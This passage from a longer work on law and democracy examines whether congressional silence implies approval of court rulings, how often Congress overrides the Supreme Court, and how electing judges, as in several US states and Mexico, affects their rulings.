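4. The legislature therefore approves of the decision, which now has its authority.

In law, a legislative override is a statute that changes the result of a court's decision, and legislative acquiescence is the inference from step 3 to step 4. Without that inference, a judge-made rule may still pass the reversibility test, but no elected body has endorsed it.

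### How the Supreme Court has used silence

In 1969 the St. Louis Cardinals traded their centre fielder, Curt Flood, to Philadelphia without asking him. Under baseball's "reserve system" he could play only for his new club. He sued under the antitrust laws, which ban agreements that restrain competition. The Supreme Court had exempted baseball from those laws in 1922 because it thought the games were local exhibitions, not interstate commerce. By the time Flood sued, hardly anyone could defend that reasoning, and the Court had refused to exempt boxing and football.

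In *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972), five of the eight justices who took part voted to keep baseball's antitrust exemption. Justice Harry Blackmun admitted that the exemption was an aberration but held that Congress had acquiesced in it. According to SABR's *Flood v. Kuhn*, a summary from a baseball research society, he called this "positive inaction" and left any illogic for Congress to remedy. Members of Congress had introduced more than fifty bills on baseball and antitrust since 1953. None became law, and the few that passed one chamber would have extended the exemption to other sports. Justice William Douglas pointed out in dissent that Congress had refused to pass those bills too. Congress's inaction could therefore mean that it liked the exemption or that it disliked exemptions in general.

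Congress finally gave major league players the same antitrust rights as other athletes in 1998. By then the players had used arbitration and bargaining to win the freedom to change clubs. The statute left the rest of the exemption unchanged. Sullivan (1999) argued that the Court should overrule *Flood* itself, as it had recently overruled another antitrust precedent that had worked badly.

In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the decision of Santa Clara County, California, to promote Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored two points more in an interview. The county was trying to bring women into skilled jobs where it employed none. The Court relied on a 1979 ruling that let private employers adopt some kinds of affirmative action. Justice William Brennan added in a footnote that Congress had not amended the statute since that ruling,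 so the justices could assume the Court had read it correctly. Justice Scalia attacked the whole doctrine of treating congressional silence as approval.

Scalia replied that a statute means what it meant to the Congress that passed it, so the wishes of a later Congress are irrelevant. He also argued that a later Congress might leave a ruling alone for reasons other than approval. Its members might be unable to agree on a replacement, unaware of the ruling, indifferent to it, or afraid to vote on it. The Court had no evidence that approval was the reason. Scalia added that the Constitution makes legislation difficult on purpose, and that judges defeat this purpose if they give legal effect to a failure to legislate.

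The justices divided over the same issue in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment* (2015). Stephen Kimble had sold Marvel's predecessor his patent on a toy for shooting foam string like Spider-Man, for about half a million dollars and 3 percent of future sales. Neither side knew about *Brulotte v. Thys Co.* (1964), which held that a patent holder cannot collect royalties on sales made after the patent expires. When Marvel learned of the case, it asked a court to confirm that the payments could stop in 2010, when the patent expired. Justice Kagan accepted the scholarly consensus that such royalties often help competition, but she and five colleagues still refused to overrule *Brulotte*.

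Kagan's main reason was that critics of a statutory ruling can ask Congress to change it. She described such rulings as "balls tossed into Congress's court". This argument concerns who should fix mistakes and doesn't depend on Congress having approved the ruling. Leaving corrections to Congress has some practical merit, because businesses can plan around a settled rule. But Kagan also argued that Congress had "spurned multiple opportunities" to reverse *Brulotte*. Congress had repeatedly amended the patent laws, once to lengthen the patent term, and had turned down bills in 1987 and 1988 that would have replaced the rule.

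Justice Alito answered in dissent that the patent statute does not mention royalties after a patent expires. In his view, the justices had invented the *Brulotte* rule, so they should not leave correcting it entirely to Congress. He also doubted that the failed bills showed congressional approval of the rule, because a bill needs sixty votes in the Senate, agreement between the two houses on every detail, and floor time that leaders may prefer to spend on something more urgent.

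### Plain silence, failed bills and re-enactment

The evidence that Congress approves of a ruling is weakest when Congress has done nothing. Federal courts interpret thousands of statutory provisions a year, and most legislators never hear about most of the decisions. People don't propose bills about rulings they have never heard of, which weakens the argument in Brennan's *Johnson* footnote that the absence of even a proposed bill is a sign of approval.

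A failed bill to override a ruling shows that somebody in Congress knew about the ruling and disliked it. It is weak evidence of what other members thought, because a bill can die in committee before most of them take a position. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, and relied partly on Congress's rejection of bills that would have given the agency that power. Nine years later, Congress gave the agency that power by statute. Baum finds that the Court has continued to rely on rejected bills and congressional inaction in recent cases on the limits of agency authority.

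Patent law now tests Kagan's reasoning. Starting in 2010, the Supreme Court narrowed what inventors can patent. Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that bipartisan groups of lawmakers have repeatedly introduced bills to change those rules for nearly a decade, and that every attempt has stalled. A future court could describe Congress's failure to pass these bills as approval of the rules, although the bills show persistent opposition in both parties.

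Re-enactment is better evidence than silence because Congress has to pass a law. In *Lorillard v. Pons* (1978), the Court presumed that legislators know how courts have interpreted a statute and adopt that interpretation when they re-enact the statute unchanged. In *Texas v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), it reasoned similarly about amendments to the federal ban on housing discrimination. The presumption is sensible when committee reports discuss the earlier decisions, or when legislators write exceptions that would be pointless if the courts had been wrong. It is much less convincing when Congress re-enacts hundreds of pages at once and nobody mentions the decision.

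Even re-enactment has not always protected a ruling. Between 1929 and 1931 the Supreme Court held that immigrants who refused to promise to bear arms could not become citizens. Congress rewrote the naturalization laws in 1940 but kept the wording of the oath. In *Girouard v. United States* (1946), the Court overruled those decisions and let a Seventh-day Adventist become a citizen, although he would serve in the army only as a noncombatant. Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone had dissented from two of the earlier decisions, but he dissented again in *Girouard* because he thought Congress had since adopted them. The majority called it "treacherous" to find a rule of law in congressional silence, a warning that Alito repeated in *Kimble*.

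### Why a disapproving legislature may do nothing

Suppose Congress passes a statute that requires larger firms to give their workers paid sick leave, and legislators intend the duty to begin at 45 workers. A court then decides that part-time workers don't count, which in practice raises the threshold to 60. Three people matter most to what happens next. The median member of the House, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, would ideally set the threshold at 50. The president would set it at 35. The third is a senator who would set it at 62. Forty other senators want a threshold at least that high, and together the 41 can deny a bill the sixty votes needed to end debate.

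If each person prefers the threshold closest to their own ideal, they will line up as follows:

| Decision-maker | Ideal | Distance from 45 | Distance from 60 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 35 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| Median House member | 50 | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| Blocking senator | 62 | 17 | 2 | 60 |

The House and the president want to restore the original threshold, but the blocking senator and her allies will not let them. The two sides cannot agree on a compromise either. The senator would accept only a threshold between 60 and 64, because anything else is further from her ideal than the court's reading of 60. The median House member would accept only one between 40 and 60. No new threshold satisfies both, so Congress does nothing.

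Congress would also have done nothing if the court had kept the threshold at 45. The same is true of any reading from 35 to 62, because the president would veto an increase and the senator would block a decrease. (This assumes that two-thirds of each house would not override a veto.) Someone who knows only that Congress stayed silent can infer that the court's reading probably lies in that range, but not that a majority approves of it or that the court read the statute correctly.

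Raising the threshold too far could leave the court with a lower one. If the judges had raised it to 70, the blocking senator would have accepted anything from 54 to 70 as an improvement. The House could then have passed a bill at about 54, and the president would have signed it. The more extreme ruling would have produced a result closer to what the House majority wanted. Judges who favour a high threshold and foresee this would stop at 62, the highest reading that Congress would leave alone.

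Political scientists and lawyers developed this kind of model in the late 1980s. Brian Marks applied it in 1988 to *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that when students received federal grants, a ban on sex discrimination in education applied only to their college's financial aid programme, not to the whole college. The House voted 375 to 32 to override the decision in 1984, but the bill died in the Senate. Congress finally overrode the decision in 1988, over President Ronald Reagan's veto. Anyone who inferred from the lack of a new statute in those four years that the House approved of the decision would have been wrong.

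John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan extended the analysis in 1990 to an agency that chooses a policy while anticipating how courts and Congress will respond. William Eskridge, a Yale law professor, applied it to civil rights in 1991. He argued that the justices often interpret a statute based partly on what the current Congress and president will tolerate, even when the Congress that passed it wanted something else.

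The model simplifies a good deal, since real disputes can rarely be reduced to positions on one line, and legislators can trade votes or attach an override to a budget that nobody is willing to block. Still, some evidence supports its central prediction. *The influence of congressional preferences on legislative overrides of Supreme Court decisions* examined overrides from 1946 to 1990 and found them more likely when a ruling was further from the views of pivotal legislators. It did not find that Congress held back when the Court seemed likely to reject the new statute.

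### How often Congress overrides the Supreme Court

In a separate 1991 study, Eskridge found that Congress had overridden 121 Supreme Court decisions interpreting statutes between 1967 and 1990. Scholars had assumed that Congress almost never did this. He and his assistants searched congressional committee reports for references to Supreme Court decisions, then checked whether the final statute changed the law.

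Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, used the same method for later years and found a steep decline in overrides. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, added a second method because committee reports had become less informative. They looked up every Supreme Court decision from the period in Westlaw, a legal database that records when later documents describe a decision as superseded by statute. They then read the statutes and rejected about half of the possible overrides they had found this way.

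| Study | Years | Where it looked | Overrides found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eskridge | 1967–1990 | Committee reports | 121 decisions |
| Hasen | 1975–2012 | Committee reports | Per two-year Congress: 12 before 1991, 5.8 in 1991–2000, 2.8 in 2001–2012 |
| Christiansen and Eskridge | 1967–2011 | Committee reports and Westlaw | 275 decisions, including 86 in the four Congresses of 1991–1998 |

The studies disagree most about the 1990s, which Hasen saw as the start of the decline and Christiansen and Eskridge called the "golden age" of overrides. Part of the dispute is over what counts as an override. Christiansen and Eskridge included any statute that materially changed the consequences of a ruling, even if the original case would have come out the same way. James Buatti and Hasen replied, in a paper announced on Election Law Blog, that only deliberate overrides should count, where the record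 shows that Congress had the decision in mind. Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo defended the broader definition in *The Conscious Congress*.

The broader definition is better for measuring how often elected legislators end up changing judge-made law. The narrower one is more relevant to acquiescence, because a legislature that changes a ruling by accident was not monitoring the courts, so its silence about other rulings is no evidence that it had considered them.

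Both sides agree that overrides became much rarer after the 1990s. Hasen blames polarization, and notes in SCOTUSblog's *Scholarship highlight* that overrides fell as Congress lost moderates. Christiansen and Eskridge object that Congress overrode more decisions in the 1990s than in the 1970s, even though it was more polarized. They suspected that Bill Clinton's impeachment in 1998 had exhausted the House Judiciary Committee, where many overrides began, but they found little support for this in their own figures, since the committee continued to report bills that became law. They also calculated that Westlaw's delay in recording overrides, which can last several years, was too short to explain the drop.

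According to SCOTUSblog, the scholars disagreed mainly about whether the decline would last. Christiansen and Eskridge expected overrides to recover and proposed *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013) as a test. In that case, the Supreme Court narrowed employers' liability for workplace harassment by counting as "supervisors" only people who could hire, fire or take similar action. The decision had several features that had made past rulings vulnerable to being overridden, including a closely divided Court and a dissent that asked Congress to step in. Christiansen and Eskridge wrote that if Congress did not override *Vance* within the decade, the downturn was probably long-term, and Congress has not overridden it.

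Congress has overridden Supreme Court rulings since the Ledbetter Act of 2009, although Roll Call describes that act as the last statute passed directly in response to one. Christiansen and Eskridge list later overrides, including one in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation. In 2022 Congress also required employers to accommodate pregnant workers. In 2015 the Court had made that duty depend on how employers treated other employees. But the experts whom Roll Call interviewed in July 2026 did not expect Congress to respond to the latest term's decisions.

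The fall in overrides weakens the case for treating Congress's silence as acquiescence. Suppose Congress is equally likely to approve or disapprove of a ruling, and never overrides one it approves of. If it overrides half of the rulings it disapproves of, its silence raises the probability of approval from 50 to 67 percent. If it overrides only one in twenty, the probability rises to just 51 percent. Courts would therefore have had better reason to infer approval in the early 1990s than they do now.

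Overrides also help some people more than others. A federal agency was visibly involved in 70 percent of the overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge studied, and Congress sided with the agency in three-quarters of those cases. Women and racial minorities did better in Congress than they had in court, contrary to what Ely's theory might suggest. The poor and prisoners rarely won an override, so the right to ask Congress for a new statute is worth much less to them than to a business or a government department.

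Christiansen and Eskridge suggest letting six justices certify a statutory problem to Congress, which would then vote, without a filibuster, on any bill its committees reported. The Congressional Review Act already gives Congress a fast track for cancelling new regulations, but there is no equivalent for court rulings.

### The Lilly Ledbetter Act

Lilly Ledbetter worked for nineteen years at a Goodyear tyre factory in Gadsden, Alabama. Near the end of her career she learned from an anonymous note that she earned less than men in the same job. In late 1997 Goodyear paid her $3,727 a month, while the lowest-paid male area manager received $4,286. She sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and a jury found that the company had discriminated against her.

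Title VII gave Lilly Ledbetter 180 days after an "unlawful employment practice" to file a charge. She argued that every paycheck reduced by past discrimination was a new violation. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (2007), five justices held instead that the 180 days began when managers set her pay, years before she knew about the gap. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg read a summary of her dissent aloud. She explained that pay differences are often small at first and that employers keep salaries secret, and she invited Congress to correct the majority's reading.

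The House passed a bill to do so two months later, by 225 votes to 199. In April 2008, the Senate voted 56 to 42 to take up the bill, short of the sixty votes required. President George W. Bush's administration had also threatened a veto. Democrats won the presidency and more Senate seats that November. The new Senate passed the bill by 61 to 36, the House agreed, and Barack Obama signed it in January 2009. The Act restarts the time limit for filing a claim with each paycheck that results from a discriminatory decision, and it covers claims dating back to the day before the Court's ruling. Ledbetter's own case was over, and she received nothing from Goodyear.

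Twenty months is quick for an override, and this one had unusual advantages. Ledbetter's story was easy to understand, a justice had publicly asked Congress to act, and women's groups campaigned for the bill. Even so, majorities in both chambers wanted the change in 2008 and could not get it. If Democrats had won slightly fewer Senate seats, a later court could have cited the failed bill as evidence that Congress accepted the decision. Hasen counts the Act as a partisan override, which is possible only when one party controls nearly the whole federal government.

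An override also depends on judges to apply it. *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides* reports that courts keep relying on precedents that Congress has overridden more than on those that the Supreme Court has overruled. Changing one statute can also weaken another. In 1991 Congress amended Title VII so that a worker could prove discrimination by showing that race or sex was one motive among several. It did not make the same change to the separate statute on age discrimination. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court treated that omission as deliberate and held that an older worker must prove that the employer would not have acted but for the worker's age. In 2021 the House voted to reverse the decision, but the Senate did not.

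### The common law and the power to replace it

The common law has a stronger democratic case than judicial readings of statutes in one respect, because a common-law rule does not displace a policy that legislators had already chosen. Many states have also adopted the common law by statute. Illinois, for example, makes English common law from before 1607 binding until the legislature repeals it. Such statutes give the oldest rules some authorization, but they do not specifically address rules that American judges created later.

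State legislatures can also respond to court decisions more easily than Congress. Most can pass a bill without the sixty-percent vote the Senate usually needs to end debate, and in most states one party controls both chambers and the governorship. A state legislature's silence is therefore somewhat better evidence of approval than Congress's, at least on subjects such as medical malpractice, where insurers, doctors and trial lawyers all follow the courts closely and can get a bill introduced. It is much weaker evidence on subjects where only one side has lobbyists.

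Illinois negligence law shows the exchange between courts and legislatures working well. Since the late nineteenth century, the state's judges had applied contributory negligence, under which an injured person whose own carelessness played any part in the accident recovered nothing. A shopper who slipped on a wet floor and lost $10,000 would get no money if a jury found her 10 percent to blame. Legislators introduced several bills to change this rule between 1976 and 1981, but none passed. In *Alvis v. Ribar* (1981), the state's supreme court refused to treat those failures as approval of the rule, observing that the court and the legislature had each been waiting for the other to act. The court adopted comparative negligence, which reduces the payment in proportion to the injured person's share of the blame, so the shopper would receive $9,000.

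In 1986 the legislature changed the judges' new rule by statute, so that an injured person who is more than half to blame recovers nothing. A shopper who was 60 percent responsible would have received $4,000 after *Alvis*, but gets nothing under the statute. The legislature kept proportional payment for everyone else. This part of the rule now has strong democratic credentials, because elected representatives considered it and wrote it into law. A common-law rule that no legislature has examined still depends on the authority of the judges who made it.

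Congress acted just as fast after *Westfall v. Erwin*, a January 1988 decision in which the Supreme Court limited a common-law immunity that protected federal employees from lawsuits over their work. By November, Congress had passed a statute that restored the protection and directed most such claims against the government instead. The override counts omit this case because they cover only rulings that interpret statutes, so they understate how often Congress corrects judges.

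### Calabresi's proposal for old statutes

If a legislature's silence does not show approval of a court's ruling, it does not show approval of an old statute either. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a federal judge, based a proposal on this point in *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982). He argued that legislatures had passed more statutes than they could keep current. A group that benefits from an outdated law only has to block its repeal, which is far easier than getting it passed again.

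Calabresi wanted courts to be able to revise such statutes the way they revise their own precedents. A judge would ask whether a statute still fitted the principles of the surrounding law. If it did not, and the legislature probably would not pass it today, the court could update it or refuse to apply it. A court might also warn that it would do so unless legislators acted. Calabresi saw this as a way to make elected representatives reconsider a law. Because the legislature could always reenact the statute, judges would not have the final word that a constitutional ruling gives them.

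California's civil code had contained a rule of contributory negligence since 1872. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), the state's supreme court replaced it with comparative negligence, reasoning that the code's drafters had meant to leave room for the common law to develop. The dissenting judges objected that only the legislature could make the change.

That is also the main objection to Calabresi. A statute has at least won a vote of elected representatives, while a court's updated version has the support of only a few judges, who must guess what a present-day legislature would do. They may mistake a law they dislike for one that is out of date. People who bargained for a statute also expect it to last until the legislature repeals it, and compromise becomes harder if a court may later take away what one side gained.

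The legislature's power to re-enact the statute does not fully answer this objection. In the sick-leave example, suppose a court decided years later that a threshold of 45 workers was outdated and raised it to 60. The House and the president would want the old number back, but the blocking senator would again prefer the court's version. Calabresi's method would therefore shift the advantage of inertia from the people who won the original vote to those who won in court. This is easiest to justify for laws that have lost their support, like the contraception ban in *Griswold*. When a statute still divides the public, judges cannot reliably tell whether it has survived because people support it or because its opponents cannot pass a bill.

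## Elected and appointed judges

Calabresi's critics object that only a few judges have approved a court's version of a statute, but in many states voters chose those judges. Federal judges never face an election, while most state judges who develop the common law do at some point. If elections work for judges as they do for legislators, these state judges' rulings may have democratic credentials that federal rulings lack.

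### How judges get and keep their seats

Each state decides how to fill its highest court. The counts below combine data from two Ballotpedia guides, *State supreme courts* and *State supreme court elections, 2026*.

| Method | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contested election with party labels | 8 | Texas, Ohio |
| Contested election without party labels | 13 | Wisconsin, Montana |
| Party nomination, then a ballot without labels | 1 | Michigan |
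| Appointment, then retention votes | 16 | Kansas, California |
| Appointment or choice by the legislature, with no popular vote | 12 | New Jersey, Virginia |

In a retention vote, voters decide whether a sitting judge should stay in office, and no one runs against the judge. In most states that use retention votes, the governor first appoints the judge from a shortlist drawn up by a nominating commission. In some others, such as Illinois and Pennsylvania, justices win their first term in a partisan election and afterwards face only retention votes.

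Gordon, in *Elected Vs. Appointed Judges*, describes the choice of how to select judges as a conflict between accountability and independence, where independence means protection from improper influence by politicians, interest groups or the public. Contested elections make judges most accountable, especially with party labels, which give voters some information about unfamiliar candidates. Life tenure, which Rhode Island gives its justices, makes judges most independent. Retention votes fall in between, because voters can remove a judge but cannot choose the successor. Political appointment for a renewable term can leave judges with little accountability or independence. Virginia's justices, for example, depend on the legislature for re-election while reviewing its statutes.

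Many European countries let a judicial council, usually a mix of judges and other lawyers, choose judges in order to limit politicians' influence. This works only if politicians do not control the council. In Spain, parliament chooses the council's twenty members by a three-fifths majority. When the council's term ended in 2018, the main parties could not agree on new members, so the old ones stayed until 2024.

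American elections also choose fewer judges than the table suggests. The Brennan Center's *Judicial Selection* (2015) found that all 21 states then holding contested elections for their highest courts filled midterm vacancies without a vote, usually by having the governor appoint a replacement. The appointee can then run as the incumbent. Incumbents won 583 of 628 state supreme court elections between 2008 and 2025, including retention elections.

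### Why elect judges

When the United States was founded, governors or legislatures chose the judges in every state. According to Ballotpedia's *Judicial election methods by state*, Mississippi introduced judicial elections in 1832, and 24 of the 34 states had elected judges by 1861. States made this change partly because of a belief that judges should answer to their communities. The modern argument for elections is that judges make law, and people who make law should answer to those it binds. An election gives judges some of the authorization and accountability that legislators have.

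The usual reply is that a judge has to apply the law even when the public would prefer a different result. A legislator who drops a bill because her constituents hate it is representing them, but a judge who convicts a defendant because the public hates him has denied him a fair trial. This reply is strong for verdicts, sentences and the rights of unpopular people, but much weaker for common-law rules such as the duty to warn about wet floors. State judges do both kinds of work, and voters cannot elect them for one kind alone.

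Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) models the trade-off in making officials face re-election. An official in the model may or may not share the voters' aims, and she knows more than they do about which decision would serve those aims. Re-election lets voters remove officials who don't share their aims, and gives the others a reason to behave. But it also tempts a well-meaning official to do what is popular when she knows it is wrong, and to neglect minorities. Officials who never face re-election do better when voters know little about an issue and won't soon learn whether the decision was good. Much of a court's work fits this description, since few voters could judge a ruling on commercial contracts, for example, even years later.

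Kansas was one of two states where voters weighed these arguments in 2026. Lawyers there elect a majority of the commission that shortlists candidates for the state's supreme court, and conservatives complained that this gave lawyers too much influence. In August, Kansans rejected an amendment to elect the justices instead. KMUW's *Kansas voters reject electing state Supreme Court justices as constitutional amendment fails* (2026) quotes a former chief justice's warning that donors would expect something for their money. Both sides were also thinking of the court's rulings protecting abortion rights and requiring more money for schools. A partial count in KCUR's *La campaña ‘vota no’ declara Victoria, rechazando la enmienda constitucional* (2026) put the vote against the amendment at about 62 percent. By declining to elect the justices themselves, voters gave the appointment system unusually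 direct authorization.

In November, about 68 percent of Montana voters approved an amendment to keep party labels off judicial ballots (Thomas, 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*). Republican legislators had wanted labels. One of them, Barry Usher, told Montana Public Radio for *CI-132* (2026) that voters struggle to find information on judicial candidates and deserve to know their core beliefs. He also said that judges should follow the Constitution and not the will of the people. These positions are consistent only if voters are choosing between ways of reading a constitution, which a party label indicates only roughly.

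### What elections do to rulings

Criminal cases offer the clearest evidence, because many voters have views on crime and researchers can measure sentences in years. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) studied 22,095 sentences from Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Trial judges there serve ten-year terms and then face a retention vote. Most voters know little about them, so one publicized case can decide what they think of a judge, and a seemingly lenient sentence is more likely to attract attention than a seemingly harsh one. Huber and Gordon therefore predicted that judges would become harsher as their election approached.

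Huber and Gordon found that Pennsylvania judges gave longer sentences as their retention elections approached. They attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, or between one and one and a half months for each case in the study. These judges rarely lose retention votes, so even a small risk of losing seems to have affected their sentencing. Communities that favour long sentences may simply elect harsher judges, and the researchers avoided this common problem by comparing sentences at different points before an election. But when Christian Dippel and Michael Poyker collected data from more states for *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?* (2019), they found the pattern in some states and not in others.

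In Pennsylvania, two people who had committed the same robbery could expect different sentences depending on when their judge was next up for election. Even if the judges were giving the public what it wanted, as a defender of elections could say, they did so unevenly.

The way judges are elected can affect how they rule on death sentences. Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly (2014), in *Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions*, examined over 12,000 decisions by state high court judges in more than 2,000 capital cases from 1980 to 2006. They found that the pressure to uphold death sentences was greatest in states with nonpartisan elections. A party label gives voters a rough idea of a judge's views. Without one, a single ruling may be all they know about the judge, so an attack on that ruling changes more minds. Keeping party labels off the ballot, as Montana has done, may therefore expose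 judges to more public pressure on controversial issues.

Canes-Wrone and colleagues found that this influence appeared only after interest groups began winning campaigns against judges over their decisions. The best-known example is from California, where voters removed Chief Justice Rose Bird and two colleagues in 1986 after a campaign about their votes against death sentences. Bird faced only a retention vote, so a judge can lose office even without an opponent.

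Simpler comparisons suggest the same but are weaker evidence. Reuters reviewed 2,102 death-penalty rulings over fifteen years and found that elected courts reversed 11 percent of the sentences and appointed courts 26 percent, according to EJI's *Elected Judges Uphold More Death Sentences, Study Finds* (2014). Justices who face retention votes reversed 15 percent, according to IAALS's *Elected State Supreme Court Justices More Likely to Uphold Death Sentences*. States that elect judges may also have different murder laws, prosecutors and defence lawyers, any of which could affect how often appeals succeed. *Judicial Politics, Death Penalty Appeals, and Case Selection* (Blume and Eisenberg, 1998) found no correlation between the method of selection and the rate of reversal.

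Elected judges do not seem to be worse than appointed judges at the rest of their job. Choi, Gulati and Posner (2007), in *Professionals or Politicians*, compared the judges of every state's highest court from 1998 to 2000. They measured effort by the number of opinions a judge wrote, and skill by how often other courts cited those opinions. Appointed judges received somewhat more citations per opinion, but elected judges wrote so many more opinions that this more than made up for the difference in quality. Choi and colleagues suggest that elected judges concentrate on serving voters, while appointed judges care more about the precedents they will leave behind.

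They also found elected judges no less independent than appointed ones, but they measured independence by how often a judge disagreed with colleagues from the same party. A judge who defies her party may still fear the voters, so this finding does not conflict with the evidence on sentencing.

### Money and campaigns

Hugh Caperton, who owned a small coal company in West Virginia, won a $50 million verdict against A.T. Massey, a much larger coal company. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin defeat a sitting justice of the state's supreme court in the 2004 election. Benjamin refused to withdraw from the appeal and joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict.

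In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Constitution required Benjamin to step aside because Blankenship's spending created a serious risk of bias. Chief Justice Roberts complained in dissent that the majority had not said how much spending was too much, and listed forty questions that lower courts would have to answer. The West Virginia court reheard the case without Benjamin and ruled for Massey again.

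The ruling deals with extreme cases in which a donor has a particular lawsuit before the court. It does little about groups such as insurers and trial lawyers, who want a whole body of law to develop in their favour and can support candidates likely to share their views. Their money gives them more influence over case law than other citizens have, so judicial elections can make judges accountable but still fall short on political equality.

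In an experiment published in 2008, the political scientist James Gibson gave survey respondents randomly varied descriptions of a judicial campaign. Respondents considered a court less legitimate when the description included campaign contributions or attack advertisements, but candidates' promises about policy made no difference. The second result bears on *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002), in which the Supreme Court ruled that states could not stop judicial candidates from announcing their views on disputed legal issues.

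In *Electing Judges* (2012), Gibson followed Kentucky residents through the 2006 campaign. He found that holding an election raised support for the courts more than the unpleasant parts of the campaign lowered it. Epstein, in *The Assault on the Assaulters of Judicial Elections*, replies that elections may well produce legitimacy but that their other disadvantages remain. Gibson measured legitimacy only in the descriptive sense, and a public that likes electing judges may not know how elections change their rulings.

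Wisconsin has since held the most expensive judicial election in American history. In April 2025 Susan Crawford, a liberal, beat Brad Schimel, a conservative, by ten points in a race that decided which side controlled the state's supreme court. FOX6 News' *County results provide insight on Chris Taylor's Wisconsin Supreme Court win* (2026) reports spending of more than $100 million. Elon Musk spent millions in support of Schimel and gave million-dollar cheques to voters. About 2.4 million people voted, roughly half of the state's adults.

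A year later, when control of the court was not at stake, another liberal, Chris Taylor, beat Maria Lazar by twenty points. Spending fell below $10 million and turnout fell to about 1.5 million voters, less than a third of adults. Taylor spent about nine times as much on television as Lazar did, according to the Associated Press's *Democratic-backed Chris Taylor wins Wisconsin Supreme Court race, growing liberal majority* (2026), and one of her advertisements argued that abortion was on the ballot. Wisconsin's judicial elections are officially nonpartisan, but Beran's *The Wisconsin GOP puts up little fight* reports that the state Democratic Party gave Taylor's campaign $775,000.

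Both results were decisive, and voters had a fair idea of what each candidate stood for, but it is harder to say what those voters authorized. The 2025 race became partly a vote on Musk, and a Wisconsin voter who supported abortion rights but disagreed with Taylor about business law could not express both opinions.

### Mexico elects its judges

Mexico has gone further than any American state. A 2024 constitutional reform required popular elections for all its federal and state judges, including Supreme Court justices. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had failed to pass earlier court reforms. Blanco (2026) explains in *Aprueban reforma judicial de Sheinbaum en México* that López Obrador asked voters to give his party, Morena, a majority large enough to reform the courts. The party's candidate, Claudia Sheinbaum, won the presidency by a wide margin that year, and the new Congress soon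 passed the reform. Elected representatives who had campaigned on the change had clearly authorized it.

The president, Congress and the courts each set up a committee to screen applicants. Candidates then ran without party labels, and parties could not campaign for them. On 1 June 2025 voters filled about 2,600 posts, including all nine seats on a smaller Supreme Court and half of the other federal judgeships. El Cronista's *El verdadero motivo de Claudia Sheinbaum para posponer la reforma judicial* (2026) reports a turnout of 13 percent, compared with about 60 percent in the presidential election a year earlier. Some ballots were up to 60 centimetres long, and most of the names on them were unfamiliar.

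Hugo Aguilar, an Indigenous lawyer who had worked for the federal government, became president of the Supreme Court after receiving the most votes, about six million in an electorate of nearly 100 million. Three of the other winners were sitting justices whom López Obrador had put forward, and a fourth had been his legal adviser. Independent en Español's *México* (2026) reports that the success of people close to the ruling party increased doubts about the judges' independence.

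Before the vote, supporters of some candidates handed out printed lists, known as *acordeones*, showing which numbers to write on the ballot. All nine Supreme Court winners were on such lists. Observers from the Organization of American States criticized the lists and the low turnout, and advised other countries in the region not to copy the model. The council of Mexico's electoral authority validated the Supreme Court election by six votes to five.

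The rules had made this outcome more likely. They kept parties out of the campaign to protect the judges' independence, but this also deprived voters of the simplest clue to what a candidate believed. When few people vote and fewer recognize the names, a group that can bring its supporters to the polls with a list of preferred candidates has a large advantage.

In May 2026 Congress postponed the second round of elections from 2027 to 4 June 2028. Sheinbaum argued that voters would find it confusing to choose judges on the same day as seventeen governors and a new lower house. Judges who were due to face voters in 2027 get an extra year in office. According to *Elecciones del Poder Judicial 2028* (Ruiz Rubio, 2026), the amendments took effect in June. They also shorten the ballot. Officials will narrow the applicants for each post to four and then draw lots to leave two. A new commission,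 with members from the three screening committees, will check that applicants meet the requirements.

Voters can compare two candidates more easily than a dozen, so the second election may be better informed. But the shorter list also gives more power to the people who draw it up. According to El Cronista, experts worry that the commission could centralize political control over candidacies. Morena and its allies hold the presidency and Congress, and if both finalists suit them, voters will have little to decide.

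### Whether elected courts represent the public better

Elected courts follow public opinion more closely on issues that voters notice. Paul Brace and Brent Boyea found that public support for the death penalty affected both who sat on elected supreme courts and how willing those judges were to uphold death sentences. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, public support had no measurable effect on courts whose judges do not face election. This is better evidence of representation than a count of reversals because it relates each court's rulings to opinion in its own state.

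However, most case law never comes up in a campaign. Wisconsin's voters heard a great deal about abortion in 2026 and probably nothing about negligence, so Taylor's victory is not evidence that they approve of the state's negligence rules. On such subjects, an elected court represents the public little better than an appointed one, although voters can remove elected judges if a rule becomes notorious.

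An elected court can represent a state better than its legislature. In 2018 Democratic candidates for the Wisconsin Assembly won more than half the votes but only 36 of the 99 seats, partly because Republicans had drawn the districts. The state's supreme court justices run statewide, so district lines don't affect their elections. In April 2023 voters gave liberals a majority on the supreme court, and that December the court ordered new legislative maps. Ely's defence of the reapportionment rulings is even stronger here, because voters across the state had elected the judges.

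Elections also let voters change constitutional case law without an amendment. In February 2022 the Democratic majority on North Carolina's supreme court held that the state constitution banned partisan gerrymandering. That November Republicans won two more seats and a majority on the court, which reheard the case and reversed the ruling in April 2023. The legislature then drew a new congressional map, and in 2024 Republicans won ten of the state's fourteen seats, up from seven.

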